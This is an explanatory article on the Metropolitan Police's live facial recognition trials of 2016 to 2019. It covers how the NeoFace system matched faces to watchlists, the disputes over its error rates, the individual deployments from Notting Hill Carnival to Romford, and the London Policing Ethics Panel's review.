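# The Metropolitan Police live facial recognition trials of 2016 to 2019 and their review by the London Policing Ethics Panel

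## How the facial recognition system worked and how its errors are counted

Between August 2016 and February 2019, London's Metropolitan Police Service (the Met) tested live facial recognition in public ten times, nine in London and one at the Port of Hull. Live facial recognition (LFR) software compares faces in live video with a stored list of face images, called a watchlist, and signals likely matches. The Met ran the trials during real police operations. Most people who walked past the cameras had not volunteered to take part, and officers stopped and sometimes arrested people the system picked out. The London Policing Ethics Panel, an independent body that the Mayor of London set up to advise on police ethics, reviewed the trials in an interim report in July 2018 and a final report in May 2019.

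The sociologist Pete Fussey and the law lecturer Daragh Murray, both of the University of Essex, studied the last six deployments, with Fussey watching on site. Their 2019 report, *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial*, also gives figures from the Met's technical team for the first four.

| Date | Place | People on watchlist | Alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28–29 August 2016 | Notting Hill Carnival | 266 | 1 |
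| 27–28 August 2017 | Notting Hill Carnival | 528 | 96 |
| 12 November 2017 | Remembrance Sunday, Whitehall | 42 | 7 |
| 13–14 June 2018 | Port of Hull, with Humberside Police | 144 | 0 |
| 28 June 2018 | Stratford (Westfield) | 489 | 5 |
| 26 July 2018 | Stratford (Westfield) | 306 | 1 |
| 17 December 2018 | Soho | 2,226 | 5 |
| 18 December 2018 | Soho | 2,226 | 9 |
| 31 January 2019 | Romford | 2,401 | 10 |
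| 14 February 2019 | Romford | 1,996 | 16 |

That makes 150 alerts, nearly two thirds of them from a single carnival weekend. The table gives little evidence that longer watchlists produced more matches, although some planners in the Met argued that they would and pressed for bigger lists as the trials went on. A list of 489 people at Stratford and one of 2,226 at Soho each produced five alerts, and the Stratford deployment was the shortest that Fussey observed. The number of alerts also depends on how long the cameras run and how dense the crowd is, so the raw totals are a poor measure of how well the system worked.

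### From camera to street stop

The Met usually set up two cameras, either on fixed mounts such as poles or on a van, and pointed them at an area called the zone of recognition. The video went straight to a computer in a control room, which was a fixed room at Stratford and the van at Soho and Romford. The software found each face in the video, turned it into a digital signature (a numerical description of the face) and compared it with the signatures already made from the watchlist photographs. Each comparison produced a similarity score between 0 and 1. When a score reached a preset threshold, the system raised an alert and showed the camera image and the watchlist photograph side by side.

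An officer then decided, on the balance of probability, whether the two pictures showed the same person. Fussey and Murray call this step adjudication. If the match looked credible, the control room radioed a description to officers on the street, who looked for the person in the crowd. If they found the person, they told them about the alert and asked for a name. Most people showed an identity document. If someone did not, officers could use a mobile fingerprint scanner, and if the person refused that too, officers could arrest them and check their identity at a police station.

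Human review of alerts was partly for legal reasons, because the Data Protection Act 2018 generally bars significant decisions about a person based solely on automated processing. But the Biometrics and Forensics Ethics Group (2019), which advises the Home Office, warned in a briefing on police use of live facial recognition that operators may start to trust every alert after seeing many correct matches, or ignore every alert after seeing many false ones.

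According to the Met's own documents, the system immediately discarded the signature of any face that matched nobody, and the force kept data from matches for 30 days. The Met built no database of people's movements from the trials and did not run the software on other camera networks.

### NeoFace and its versions

The Met used NeoFace Watch, software made by the Japanese company NEC, as NEC's *Metropolitan Police deploy NeoFace Watch* confirms. It changed the matching algorithm during the two and a half years of trials, and brought in apparently better cameras between the Soho and Romford trials.

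It is unclear when the algorithm changed. Fussey and Murray write that the Met introduced a reportedly more accurate version, NeoFace M20, ahead of Remembrance Sunday in November 2017. But a few paragraphs earlier they contradict this, writing that the first three deployments, which include Remembrance Sunday, used a different and apparently less effective algorithm. The seven alerts on Remembrance Sunday, from a watchlist of only 42 people, look more like the results from the 2017 Carnival than those from later deployments. This might suggest the older algorithm, but it is weak evidence without knowing how many faces passed the cameras. The safe reading is that M20 was in place by the Hull deployment in June 2018 and that its use on Remembrance Sunday is unsettled.

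Accuracy figures for one version of the software do not carry over to another. Tony Mansfield of the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, tested a later version, NeoFace V4, on video from police deployments in London and Cardiff in 2022. In *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (2023), he reports that the software recognised 89% of the test subjects on its list and raised a false alert for about one passer-by in 6,000, with a list of 10,000 images. For earlier versions, he cites a recognition rate of about 72% and a false alert rate of about one in 1,000, on much shorter lists.

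### The threshold

In all six deployments that Fussey observed, the Met set the threshold at 0.55, the manufacturer's recommended value. The score measures how alike two images are, so a score of 0.55 does not mean there is a 55% chance that they show the same person. Someone has to check matches to find out how often those with a given score are correct.

Lowering the threshold makes the system flag more of the wanted people who walk past, but also more strangers who look like them. Fussey and Murray list the score of every alert at Soho and Romford. Officers completed an identity check in 17 cases there, and found that eight matches were correct and nine were wrong. The nine wrong matches scored between 0.55 and 0.60, while six of the eight correct ones scored 0.61 or more, one of them 0.83. A threshold of 0.61 would therefore have prevented all nine mistaken stops but lost two of the eight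 correct identifications.

Seventeen cases are far too few to choose a setting by, and they leave out any wanted person who scored below 0.55 and was missed. Still, the recommended value looks low in hindsight. The default in the software that Mansfield tested was 0.6, and a November 2025 trial of LFR for immigration enforcement at the port of Holyhead used 0.64. Biometric Update's *No false alerts in UK PoC of live facial recognition* reports that the Holyhead trial produced no incorrect alerts among roughly 7,500 faces. Scores from different versions of NeoFace may not be directly comparable, so some of the difference in settings could come from the software.

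The threshold can also affect how evenly false alerts are spread across ethnic groups, so choosing it is not a purely technical decision. With V4, Mansfield found no statistically significant imbalance between ethnic groups in false alerts at 0.6 or above. At 0.58 and 0.56, false alerts became more common, and significantly more Black test subjects had one than Asian or White subjects. These results do not prove that the Met's older software had the same skew at 0.55.

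The 0.55 threshold did not apply to the handheld devices that officers carried on the street, which ranked possible matches by score and displayed some that fell below it.

### How officers built a watchlist

Fire Safety Matters' *The Met trials live facial recognition* (2018) described the watchlist as a list of offenders wanted by the police and courts, but its contents were broader, at least early on. At Stratford, senior officers told Fussey that the list covered "missing and wanted people", and some mentioned other offences of local interest. From Soho onwards, the stated criterion narrowed to people wanted in relation to violent offences.

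The Met made a new list for each observed deployment, and much of the work was manual:

1. Officers usually started from the Emerald Warrant Management System, the Met's record of outstanding warrants, and filtered it by type of crime. This gave them a name and a date of birth but no photograph, because Emerald holds none.
2. They retyped the details into the Police National Computer, which records arrests, charges and court decisions, and into a platform that links the Met's own databases. There they looked for a custody photograph, an ethnicity code and details of the offence.
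3. Where the photograph had not reached that platform, they opened the separate custody image database, took a screenshot, cropped it and moved it into the watchlist by hand.
4. The software then converted the finished set of photographs into signatures.

Some watchlist entries were incomplete and others appeared twice. Several officers also told Fussey that names went onto the lists directly from the Met's crime reporting system, which contains unfiltered statements by victims and witnesses. Others in the force disputed this, and Fussey and Murray do not resolve the disagreement.

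A list made this way was always somewhat out of date by the time the cameras went on. The source databases updated at different speeds, and the retyping took so long that officers finished the Soho list nearly two weeks before they used it. The Met promised in its July 2018 data protection assessment to review each list no more than two days before an operation. It left this promise in the version of the assessment for Soho but removed it before Romford.

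Out-of-date data causes errors that a better algorithm cannot fix. At Romford, officers stopped a 15-year-old boy after the system correctly recognised him, although the criminal justice system had already dealt with his case, and he counts as a correct match in the statistics.

### What the blue list was for

The system produces an alert only when it matches a face to the watchlist. If it fails to match a wanted person who walks past, nobody knows that person was there, so police cannot use the operational watchlist to count how many people the system missed.

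The Met tested the system with a second list, the blue list, which held photographs of police officers, technical staff and others taking part in the trial. These people walked past the cameras during the deployment, and the testers knew how many times they passed. The true recognition rate is the proportion of those passes on which the system recognised them. The College of Policing's *Key performance metrics* (2022), national guidance still on the College's website in July 2026, says that sending known people past the cameras in this way is the only way to measure this rate.

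### Two error rates

Public argument about the trials has largely been an argument about what to divide by. Both sides start from the number of false alerts.

One measure is the share of alerts that are false. Big Brother Watch, a privacy campaign group that sent observers to the deployments, uses this measure. It lists 175 matches by the Met since 2016, of which 150 (86%) were false, though it gives the figure as 84.7%. The College of Policing uses the false alert rate, which is the number of false alerts divided by the number of people who pass through the zone of recognition. It suggests that this rate should be 0.1% or less in most situations.

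The two measures can give very different results. In an invented example, 20,000 people walk past a camera and five of them are on the watchlist. The system recognises four of the five and raises a false alert for one in every 1,000 of the others, or about 20 people. Officers then have 24 alerts, of which 20, or 83%, are false. Those 20 people are only 0.1% of everyone who walked past.

The gap comes from the rarity of wanted people. Let *p* be the proportion of passers-by who are on the list, *t* the true recognition rate, and *f* the chance that someone who is not on the list sets off an alert. Then:

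false share of alerts = *f*(1 − *p*) ÷ (*f*(1 − *p*) + *tp*)

When *p* is very small, even a tiny *f* produces far more false alerts than correct ones. If the same crowd contained 500 listed people instead of five, the same software would produce 400 correct alerts and about 20 false ones, and the false share of alerts would drop from 83% to about 5%. That share is a bad way to compare algorithms because it depends on how many people in the crowd are listed, but it is the figure that matters to an officer deciding whether to trust an alert and stop a stranger. The false alert rate measures a passer-by's risk of being wrongly flagged on one walk past the camera. It can make a real burden look negligible, since a camera that scans 5,000 faces an hour at the College's 0.1% would still flag five wrong people every hour.

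The error rate also depends on which alerts are counted as false. Thompson (2019), in *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases*, reported that the system was 81% inaccurate in the six deployments that Fussey observed, because only eight of 42 alerts were correct. This treats every alert without a confirmed identity as an error, including 20 that officers never checked because they dismissed 16 as not credible and lost four people in the crowd. Most of the dismissed alerts were probably false (some paired a man with a woman), but Fussey and Murray count only verified matches, correct or incorrect. On that basis, 14 of the 22 completed identity checks, or 64%, showed that the system had the wrong person. An evaluation of similar trials in South Wales used the operator's judgement instead. Applied to the Met's 42 alerts, that rule gives 16 false ones, or 38%, but it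 counts as correct all 14 alerts that identity checks disproved.

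## Notting Hill Carnival, Remembrance Sunday and Hull, and the request for an ethics review

Detective Inspector Nigel Nelson wrote in *Metropolitan Police Service Privacy Impact Assessment* (2018) that the Met chose ten events "representing different physical and policing environments" to learn where LFR worked best for tracing wanted people and making public events safer. By the fourth deployment, at Hull, a London Assembly committee had asked the Mayor to halt the trials, and the Mayor had instead referred them to the ethics panel.

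### Notting Hill Carnival, 2016 and 2017

Notting Hill Carnival is a street festival that celebrates London's African Caribbean community and fills part of west London for two days every August. The Met said it used facial recognition there because of the size of the crowd. A spokesman told The Independent that the force wanted to see whether the system could help to identify "known offenders in large events" (Sharman, 2018, *Metropolitan Police's facial recognition technology 98% inaccurate, figures show*).

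In 2016 the Met said the cameras would help it find wanted offenders, people whose bail conditions barred them from Carnival, and "known criminals". The watchlist contained 266 people. The system raised one alert in two days, and the force reported afterwards that the equipment had identified nobody. Fussey and Murray knew of no effort to engage the public or campaign groups before this first deployment, and they thought this lack of engagement was inconsistent with the official code of practice on surveillance cameras.

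Big Brother Watch (2017) published a letter to the Met Commissioner from 13 groups, including Liberty, the Runnymede race equality charity and Black Lives Matter UK, asking the force to drop its plan to use live facial recognition at a second Carnival. Much of the letter would have applied to a deployment anywhere. The groups argued that Parliament had never considered the technology, since the 2012 Act that regulates surveillance cameras does not mention it, and that no regulator was clearly responsible for it. They also complained that the Met had not disclosed whose software it was using or how accurate the software was.

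The objection specific to Carnival was about race. Research had found that some facial recognition software misidentifies black people and women more often than others, and the signatories knew of no independent test of the Met's system for this bias. They thought it wrong to try out the system twice on a mainly black crowd when deaths of black people after police contact had already damaged trust. They also refused to call its use a trial, because the Met had admitted there were "no timescales" for it.

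The Met did not reply before the event and went ahead. Its argument about large crowds explains why it would choose a festival, but not why it chose this one two years running. The deployment also could not show whether the system made more mistakes with black faces. According to Big Brother Watch's *The Lawless Growth of Facial Recognition in UK policing* (2018), officers said they would not record the ethnicity of the people the system picked out, because they considered the data unnecessary.

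After further protest, the force let observers from Big Brother Watch, Liberty and StopWatch, a group that campaigns on police stops, watch the system for five to ten minutes. They saw two alerts, and both matched a woman in the crowd to a man on the watchlist. The watchlist had grown to 528 people and again mixed people wanted for arrest with "known criminals". A Home Office minister, Baroness Williams, later told a parliamentary committee that it included people involved in sexual assault.

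The system produced 96 alerts over the weekend, and only one was correct. Officers stopped that person, but the watchlist data was out of date and the police no longer wanted them. This seems to be the person Sky News reported as wrongly detained. The Met said it had not technically arrested them, and had released them after realising they had already been dealt with for a public order offence.

The argument over Carnival continues. Big Brother Watch (2025) published another joint letter in August 2025, from 11 groups, asking the Commissioner to reverse a decision to use LFR at that year's event.

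### Remembrance Sunday, 2017

On Remembrance Sunday the royal family and senior politicians lay wreaths at the Cenotaph in Whitehall, in front of a large crowd. The Met described this deployment, like the one at Carnival, as a test of finding known offenders at a big event. But Big Brother Watch reported that the list held 42 "fixated" people, known for frequently contacting public figures, and that none of them was wanted for arrest. The Fixated Threat Assessment Centre, a joint unit of the Met, the Home Office and the Department of Health, identifies such people. Many of them have serious mental health problems.

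This account conflicts with the official statements, including the Met's about offenders and Williams's in March 2018 that police compared faces only with images of people they wanted or had banned from attending. Big Brother Watch's version is still much more believable. In answer to one of its freedom of information requests, the Met said that the photographs came "usually outside a protected site or during a previous event". That is an odd source for pictures of wanted criminals, since the police normally have custody photographs of them. Nelson's assessment also lists uses well beyond catching suspects, including spotting people who might be drawn to an event and pose a risk to it or to themselves, and finding people with mental health issues who are at risk of harm.

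When the system correctly identifies someone wanted on a court warrant, officers can arrest them. The people on the Remembrance Sunday list were not wanted and were free to attend, so it was much less clear what officers should do on finding one. The system raised seven alerts that day, one of which was correct. Some officers told Big Brother Watch that police had ejected the person from the event, while others said police had in effect accompanied them through the service.

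It also changes the case for scanning everybody else. The public had heard about a tool for catching offenders, but the Met was using it here to keep track of people because of their behaviour and perhaps their health. The force told Big Brother Watch that it had not consulted mental health groups. In the Met's defence, protecting public figures at an outdoor ceremony is a serious purpose, and a list of 42 people drawn up for that event is arguably better targeted than one of 528 for Carnival. But the Met would have had to make that case openly, and its public explanation was about offenders.

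People in the crowd could easily have missed what the cameras were for. Even in July 2018, Nelson's assessment let commanders decide whether to put up signs. Any signs were to read "Police Operation - Cameras in Use", with no mention of facial recognition. Leaflets were to explain the operation and link to a survey.

### The Port of Hull, June 2018

On 13 and 14 June 2018 the Met took the system to the docks at Hull, about 150 miles north of London, to assist Humberside Police. The location fits Nelson's plan, which included transport hubs. The watchlist contained 144 people, and the system raised no alerts in the two days.

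This does not show whether anyone on the list came through the port. The absence of false alerts looks like a big improvement on Carnival, but the reason is hard to identify because the list and setting were different and the Met was probably using a newer algorithm by then.

Hull attracted far less attention than the London deployments. Dearden (2018), in *Facial recognition trial in London results in zero arrests, Metropolitan Police confirm*, mentioned it in early July as one of the earlier trials. But City Hall left it out of its list of deployments later that month, and so did Nelson five days after that. It remains unclear who was on the watchlist and what the Met or Humberside Police told people at the port.

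### Where the 98% figure came from

In May 2018 Sharman reported that more than 98% of the Met's alerts were false. Figures released under a freedom of information request showed that only two of 104 alerts were correct. These alerts came from the first three deployments. Big Brother Watch published the same figures that week and says it obtained them through its own requests.

Neither correct match led to an arrest. The police no longer wanted the person matched at Carnival, and the person matched on Remembrance Sunday was on the list without being wanted.

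The Met did not dispute the count, but said it did not consider the wrong matches to be "false positives" because officers checked every alert afterwards. This argument has some merit. Officers at the 2017 Carnival told observers that the system had made around 35 false matches that day and that they had stopped about five people as a result. If those estimates are right, the checks prevented roughly six out of seven mistaken stops. But a wrong match is still an error if an officer later catches it, and about five people had to prove who they were after being wrongly matched.

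The 98% figure is correct as a share of alerts, though false alerts would be a far smaller share of the faces scanned. A better reason for caution is that 95 of the 102 false alerts came from the 2017 Carnival weekend, on software that the Met later replaced. EachOther's *Facial recognition must not have gender or racial bias* reports that 96% of matches were wrong over eight deployments up to the end of 2018, but 96 of the 124 alerts in that period came from the same weekend.

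Fussey and Murray describe the number as a figure for police forces nationally, but it covers only the Met. South Wales Police, the other force in Big Brother Watch's figures, had 2,451 false alerts out of 2,685, or 91%. Big Brother Watch's combined figure of 95% seems to be a simple average of the two forces' rates. Adding up all their alerts gives 92%.

These figures don't describe the system the Met uses today. Between September 2024 and September 2025, the force made 962 arrests following LFR deployments, and the system wrongly flagged 10 people, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. The error rate has fallen, but eight of the 10 were black, so the concern about race that the 13 groups raised in 2017 remains, although ten cases are too few to prove much.

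### The Assembly asks for a halt

The Mayor had announced the ethics review two months before the 98% figure came out, so the figure did not cause it. The pressure for a review came from the London Assembly, whose 25 elected members hold the Mayor to account. Their concerns were mostly about law and consent.

In September 2017 Renate Samson, then chief executive of Big Brother Watch, gave evidence to the Assembly's GLA Oversight Committee at a session on how London's public bodies handle personal data. The committee's chair, Len Duvall, later took up the subject in a letter to the Mayor, Sadiq Khan. Infosecurity Magazine's *Mayor Urged to Halt “Intrusive” Met Facial Recognition Trials* quotes it at length. Duvall called it "extremely disappointing" that the Met had run trials at Carnival with so little public engagement, and said that press releases were not enough. He saw a strong case for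 stopping the trials until there was a legal framework, which either the government or the Mayor's Office for Policing and Crime (MOPAC), the body that oversees the Met, could draw up. He warned that without one the force was endangering policing by consent, the British principle that police authority depends on public approval.

The date of the letter is a little uncertain. The London Assembly's *Statement from Len Duvall AM on facial recognition technology* (2018) dates the request to February 2018. But Big Brother Watch's *Our recommendations to TfL and concerns about Facial Recognition* (2017), dated November, already describes a letter from the committee to the Mayor on the same subjects, so either the committee wrote twice or one of the dates is wrong.

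Khan replied on 5 March 2018 but did not suspend the trials. He said that the London Policing Ethics Panel would look at the technology and that the Met was working on a public engagement strategy. Biometric Update's *London Policing Ethics Panel to review use of facial recognition* adds that the Met was to set up a governance board, and that Sophie Linden, the deputy mayor for policing and crime, would keep working with the force as the trials continued. Duvall called the referral "good news", although his committee had asked for the trials to be halted. The Met then deployed the system at Hull and once at Stratford before the panel published anything.

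Khan probably could not have ordered the Met to stop. The Mayor of London's *Zoe Garbett AM live facial recognition consultation response*, a 2026 reply to Assembly member Zoë Garbett, says that the decision to use LFR is the Met's alone because the force is operationally independent. If that was also true in 2018, Khan could only press the Met to stop. In *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London*, Garbett (2026) had called on the force to stop using LFR immediately, while the government was still consulting on facial recognition.

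### What City Hall asked of the panel

City Hall formally announced the review on 16 March 2018, in the Mayor of London's *Ethics Panel to consider use of facial recognition technologies* (2018). The panel was to examine the Met's use of facial recognition as part of a wider look at digital policing, then give the Mayor general recommendations on how such technology could keep the public safe while respecting people's rights. In the same announcement, City Hall also asked the panel to study how the Met set priorities as its budget shrank.

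The review followed a request to stop the trials, but the stated reasons for it were vague. Linden said that the panel would help her and the Mayor oversee the Met and make sure that its work met "the highest ethical standard". The announcement mentioned neither the Assembly's request nor any doubt about whether the trials were legal. However, MayorWatch's *Met urged to set out legal basis for facial recognition technology* reported that Khan had asked for the review in response to concerns about legality and a lack of oversight.

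The committee's letter may not have been the only reason for the panel's review. When the panel reported in July, the Mayor of London's *Ethics Panel delivers recommendations for use of facial recognition* (2018) described a six-month investigation. That would mean it began in January, before the date the Assembly gives for its committee's request. The six-month figure may be approximate, or the panel may already have been looking at the subject.

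The panel had four members. Suzanne Shale, its new chair, was an independent ethics consultant known for helping health care organisations respond when patients were harmed. Deborah Bowman was a professor of bioethics at St George's, University of London. Priya Singh had been an executive in medical and legal services, and Leif Wenar held a chair in philosophy and law at King's College London. City Hall's descriptions of them mention no experience of policing or computer science. They were well placed to judge whether the trials were fair and open, but less well placed to check the software. They relied on the Met for details of how it used the software.

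The panel could not suspend a deployment or make the Met follow its advice. When it reported, Linden promised that City Hall would work with senior officers to make sure the force carried out the panel's recommendations.

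## Stratford, Soho and Romford

The Met kept using the system while the ethics panel was carrying out its review. On 28 June 2018, two weeks after Hull, it set up cameras at the Westfield shopping centre in Stratford, east London. This was the first deployment the Essex researchers observed. Fussey attended the briefings and debriefings for all six remaining deployments. During the deployments, he spent most of his time in the control room, watching officers decide how to respond to alerts. Murray analysed the law.

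Thompson wrote that the Met had commissioned Fussey and Murray's report, but they say it was funded from outside the force, through a project of the Economic and Social Research Council, a public research funder. They checked their record of every stop with the Met's technical team so that both would use the same figures. They started too late to examine why the Met had decided to try the system.

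### Stratford, June and July 2018

At the briefing on 28 June, an officer told colleagues that the technology was "100% effective in spotting those uploaded into the system". The system raised five alerts that day. Nobody acted on the first because the officers assigned to make stops were not yet in position. Control room staff judged the other four credible, sometimes immediately, but identity checks showed that all four were misidentifications.

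Hannah Couchman of Liberty told Dearden that she was in the control room when an alert came up for a young black man. She saw little similarity between the two pictures and expected an officer to compare them, but someone in the control room immediately radioed out a description. By the time she reached the bridge where the cameras stood, two officers had taken the man aside. He turned out his pockets and showed a travel card with his photograph on it, and they let him go. Officers had little time to think because they stood under the cameras or a few metres behind them, and a person who set off an alert was walking past them within seconds.

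The second Stratford deployment, on 26 July, ran for ten hours and produced a single alert. Officers lost the person in the crowd, found them again through the shopping centre's security cameras, and discovered that this match was wrong too. Some officers blamed the Met's publicity for the low number of alerts. One said that "by the afternoon everyone in the neighbourhood knew about the trial". They may have been right, but the watchlist was also shorter than in June, and one day's results are not enough to tell which explanation is correct.

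The cameras may have been in the wrong place. The Met justified the July deployment with crime figures for Newham, the borough that includes Stratford. Newham had the fourth highest rate of violence and the fifth highest rate of robbery among London's 32 boroughs. But the offences clustered elsewhere in the borough, including an area separated from the cameras by several railway lines, a main road and another shopping centre. Senior officers also said that homeless people were responsible for much of the crime, though very few homeless people spend time in Westfield, which is largely private and strictly managed. Local officers later confirmed to the researchers that the intelligence was about the surrounding areas.

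Officers gave other reasons for being there, including deterring crime and reassuring the public. Fussey and Murray found no evidence for these wider benefits, although they thought some officers' accounts of a deterrent effect were credible. The Met cited a "community impact assessment" as evidence that it was reassuring people, but its planners had compiled the assessment from police statistics and intelligence without asking any residents about facial recognition.

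At Stratford, people who did not want the cameras to scan them could either walk a detour that added 18 minutes or pay to go through the Underground station's ticket barriers. At Romford, they could avoid the cameras by crossing the street.

### Soho, December 2018

The Met took the system to Soho, in London's West End, on 17 and 18 December. By then it had limited the watchlist to people wanted for violent offences and had chosen places closer to the crime it was trying to address. The timing was odd, though, because the cameras ran on a Monday and a Tuesday from about 8am to 4pm, while serious violence in Soho, according to the briefings, peaked at weekends between 11pm and 4am.

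The Met did this because it wanted to measure how the system performed in daylight and did not want to move stretched night teams on a weekend before Christmas. These are sensible reasons for scheduling an experiment, but they do little to justify scanning shoppers to catch violent offenders, which was the purpose the Met gave the public.

Dearden (2018), in *Facial recognition cameras scanning unwitting tourists and Christmas shoppers*, described an unmarked green van, two knee-high signs and a few small posters on lampposts. She questioned people who had passed the cameras, and none had noticed the van, signs or posters. On the first morning, at Cambridge Circus, the signs stood inside the area the cameras covered, so the system could scan people before they could read the signs.

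Three of the five alerts on 17 December show how poorly the categories "correct" and "wrong" describe what happened on the street:

- At 11:24 the system matched a man to someone else on the watchlist. Officers stopped him, suspected that he had given a false name and scanned his fingerprints, which showed that the police wanted him for something unrelated. They arrested him. The Met did not count this as an arrest through facial recognition, and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, called it "pure luck".
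- At 13:20 the system correctly matched a man listed for serious violence. He said that the courts had already dealt with that offence, and the Police National Computer, which was more up to date than the watchlist, showed him as wanted only for malicious communications. Officers arrested him for that, although it would probably not have put him on the list.
- At 13:28 officers rejected an alert for the first time in any of the observed deployments, because the woman in the watchlist photograph was much older than the person on camera.

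The second man's arrest was the first to result from a correct alert since the trials began in August 2016. The six deployments up to July 2018 had cost more than £200,000 and led to no arrests, according to The Independent's *Police stop people for covering their faces from facial recognition camera*.

Officers then began to reject alerts more often. Of nine alerts on 18 December, they dismissed six, including two that matched a man with a woman. They lost two more people in the crowd. The camera had caught only the face of one of them, so the control room had to ask colleagues to look for a blond man in his twenties in Leicester Square.

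The remaining alert was correct, but the officers in the van nearly missed it. They could not enlarge the picture on the screen, and the radio was working badly. One officer left to find the man while the others were starting to think that the ages did not fit. By then their colleague had stopped him, and an identity check confirmed that he was wanted.

### Romford, January and February 2019

Romford, on London's eastern edge, accounted for most of the correct matches and most of the controversy. On 31 January the cameras stood near the station. That afternoon the system correctly identified the 15-year-old boy whose criminal case was already closed. He walked past again just over an hour later and set off a second alert.

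Police arrested eight people that day, but only two of the arrests followed from camera alerts. Fussey and Murray trace the other six:

- An officer saw someone using a hood to hide their face, photographed them with a handheld device and got a match to the watchlist. The person was wanted for a serious offence.
- Security guards in a nearby shopping centre caught two suspected shoplifters. An officer from the deployment came to help and checked their faces against the watchlist. They were not on it, but officers arrested them over the alleged shoplifting.
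- Two people walked past the information boards and ran down a side street. Officers chased and searched them, then arrested them for drug offences.
- Officers searched another person who had avoided the van, and made a further drugs arrest.

The Independent attributes three arrests to the technology, including the 15-year-old's. It says he was arrested on suspicion of robbery and then released, but the Essex table records that officers took no action against him. The two lists also give different numbers of drugs arrests. The Essex version is probably more reliable because it was checked with the Met's technical team, but the difference remains unexplained.

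Four of the eight people arrested had come to officers' attention by avoiding the cameras. Before Soho, the Met said that anyone who declined to be scanned "will not be viewed as suspicious by police officers" without additional information, but before Romford it said that they would "not necessarily" be viewed as suspicious. The briefing at Soho nevertheless told officers to consider stopping people who seemed to be avoiding the cameras intentionally. The police told the researchers that they had stopped nobody at Soho for this. Carlo disputes that, and says that officers stopped a young man because he had pulled a scarf over his face in the cold, which made him late for work.

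One of the four avoiders at Romford was on the watchlist, so avoidance was not always innocent. But nobody published a count of the people officers stopped for avoiding the cameras and then let go, and without one it is hard to judge from the arrests whether avoidance is a useful sign. The drug offences were less serious than the violence the Met had cited to justify the cameras. The trial also ended early, at about 4:30pm, because too many officers were busy with the arrests.

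In the best-known incident of the day, a man pulled his clothing over the lower part of his face as he passed the cameras, and officers stopped him and then fined him. Carlo told The Independent that there was nothing suspicious about him, that the officers became "accusatory and aggressive", and that the £90 fine was for swearing when he told them to go away. The Met said that he had been acting suspiciously, and that after the stop he "became aggressive and made threats towards officers".

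Both sides say that the man became agitated, but Big Brother Watch's *At Met Police facial recognition trial in Romford people stopped and searched* (2019) says this happened only after police had surrounded him. *Pedestrian fined for covering face during facial recognition trial* (Thompson, 2019) reported that a crew from the BBC technology programme Click filmed the incident. One of the Essex researchers watched unreleased media footage and saw a confrontation that escalated, but did not decide who was to blame. Early in the footage, an officer photographs the man with a handheld device, with no sign that he had agreed, and compares his face with the watchlist, finding no match. Officers therefore checked the man's face even though he had tried to hide it from the cameras, and the fine was for his reaction to the stop.

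### Handheld devices on the last day

The Met returned to Romford on 14 February for the final deployment. Officers on the street made heavy use of handheld devices, which had mostly failed or gone unused at Stratford and Soho. The devices received each alert at the same moment as the control room, so that officers could make a second check by comparing the pictures with the person in front of them.

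In practice, the street officers making the second check never turned down a stop that the control room had asked for, but they often stopped people whose matches it had rejected or was still discussing. They made the decisive choice in at least five cases. Two of those matches were correct and led to arrests, and three were wrong. Officers inside the van had decided to intervene whenever they disagreed about a match.

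Fussey and Murray write that the control room had discarded all three of the wrong matches. In their table, however, the control room was too busy to deal with one of the alerts because another had come in a minute earlier, and it rejected a second match only after the stop.

That last case was a 14-year-old boy in school uniform. Five plainclothes officers surrounded him about 20 metres from the van and led him by the wrists into a side street. A researcher nearby saw that he was distressed and intimidated. The similarity score was 0.56, barely over the threshold. The control room rejected the match, so the street officers would probably have left him alone if they had waited for its decision. But they would also have missed one of the two people they correctly arrested on their own initiative, because the control room had rejected that match too.

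### How 46 alerts became three percentages

The totals below combine the figures from the accounts of the six deployments. The analysis excludes three alerts that occurred before the street teams were in place and a fourth that occurred when the 15-year-old walked past the cameras a second time.

| Deployment | Alerts | Left out | Rejected by officers | Lost in crowd | Checked and wrong | Checked and correct |
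|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stratford, 28 June | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Stratford, 26 July | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Soho, 17 December | 5 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Soho, 18 December | 9 | 0 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Romford, 31 January | 10 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Romford, 14 February | 16 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| **Total** | **46** | **4** | **16** | **4** | **14** | **8** |

Officers tried to stop 26 of the 42 people who remain. The last row gives all three published error rates. The 81% is the share of alerts that were not confirmed as correct (34 of 42), the 64% is the share of completed identity checks that showed the match was wrong (14 of 22), and the 38% is the share of alerts that officers rejected (16 of 42). The third method gives an error rate of zero for Stratford, even though every match that officers checked there was wrong.

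Headlines often stated the 81% figure more strongly than the data support. Davies (2019), in *Over 80% of facial recognition suspects flagged by London's Met Police*, reported for ABC News that 81% of the suspects the system flagged were innocent, and Thompson wrote much the same. But nobody knows who 20 of those 34 people were, so the error rate could be anywhere from 33%, if all 20 alerts were correct, to 81%, if all were false. It is probably nearer the top of that range, since some of the rejected pairs differed in sex or ethnicity.

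It may not be right at the top, however, because officers were poor judges of the correct matches too. In three of the eight, at least one officer who compared the pictures thought they showed different people or was coming to that view. These were the match the control room rejected on the last day at Romford, the one the van crew doubted at Soho, and the match with the man wanted for malicious communications. The officer who arrested him looked at the footage afterwards and instantly judged it a false match. Some of the 16 people officers dismissed could therefore have been on the watchlist.

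"Innocent" is also the wrong word, because an identity check establishes whether someone is the person in the photograph, not whether they have done anything wrong. The first man stopped at Soho was wanted, even though the match was false. The 15-year-old stopped at Romford was correctly matched but was not wanted.

### What a threshold of 0.60 would have done

Fussey and Murray's scores for Soho and Romford include alerts where officers rejected the match or lost the person in the crowd. The table below shows the result of applying a threshold of 0.60 to all 37 alerts in the analysis from those two places.

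| Outcome | Alerts at 0.55 | Still an alert at 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| Checked and correct | 8 | 6 |
| Checked and wrong | 9 | 1 |
| Rejected by officers | 16 | 2 |
| Lost in crowd | 4 | 0 |
| **Total** | **37** | **9** |

Officers would have received about a quarter as many alerts. Of the people whose identity they checked, one in seven would have been the wrong person, instead of nine in 17. The system would not have produced the schoolboy's match or most of the matches that officers argued over in the van.

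Two arrests would have been lost, both from matches that scored 0.56. One was of the man wanted for malicious communications, who probably did not belong on the list. The other was of the person whom the control room rejected on the last day. The table does not list what that person was wanted for, so it is hard to know how much losing that arrest would have mattered.

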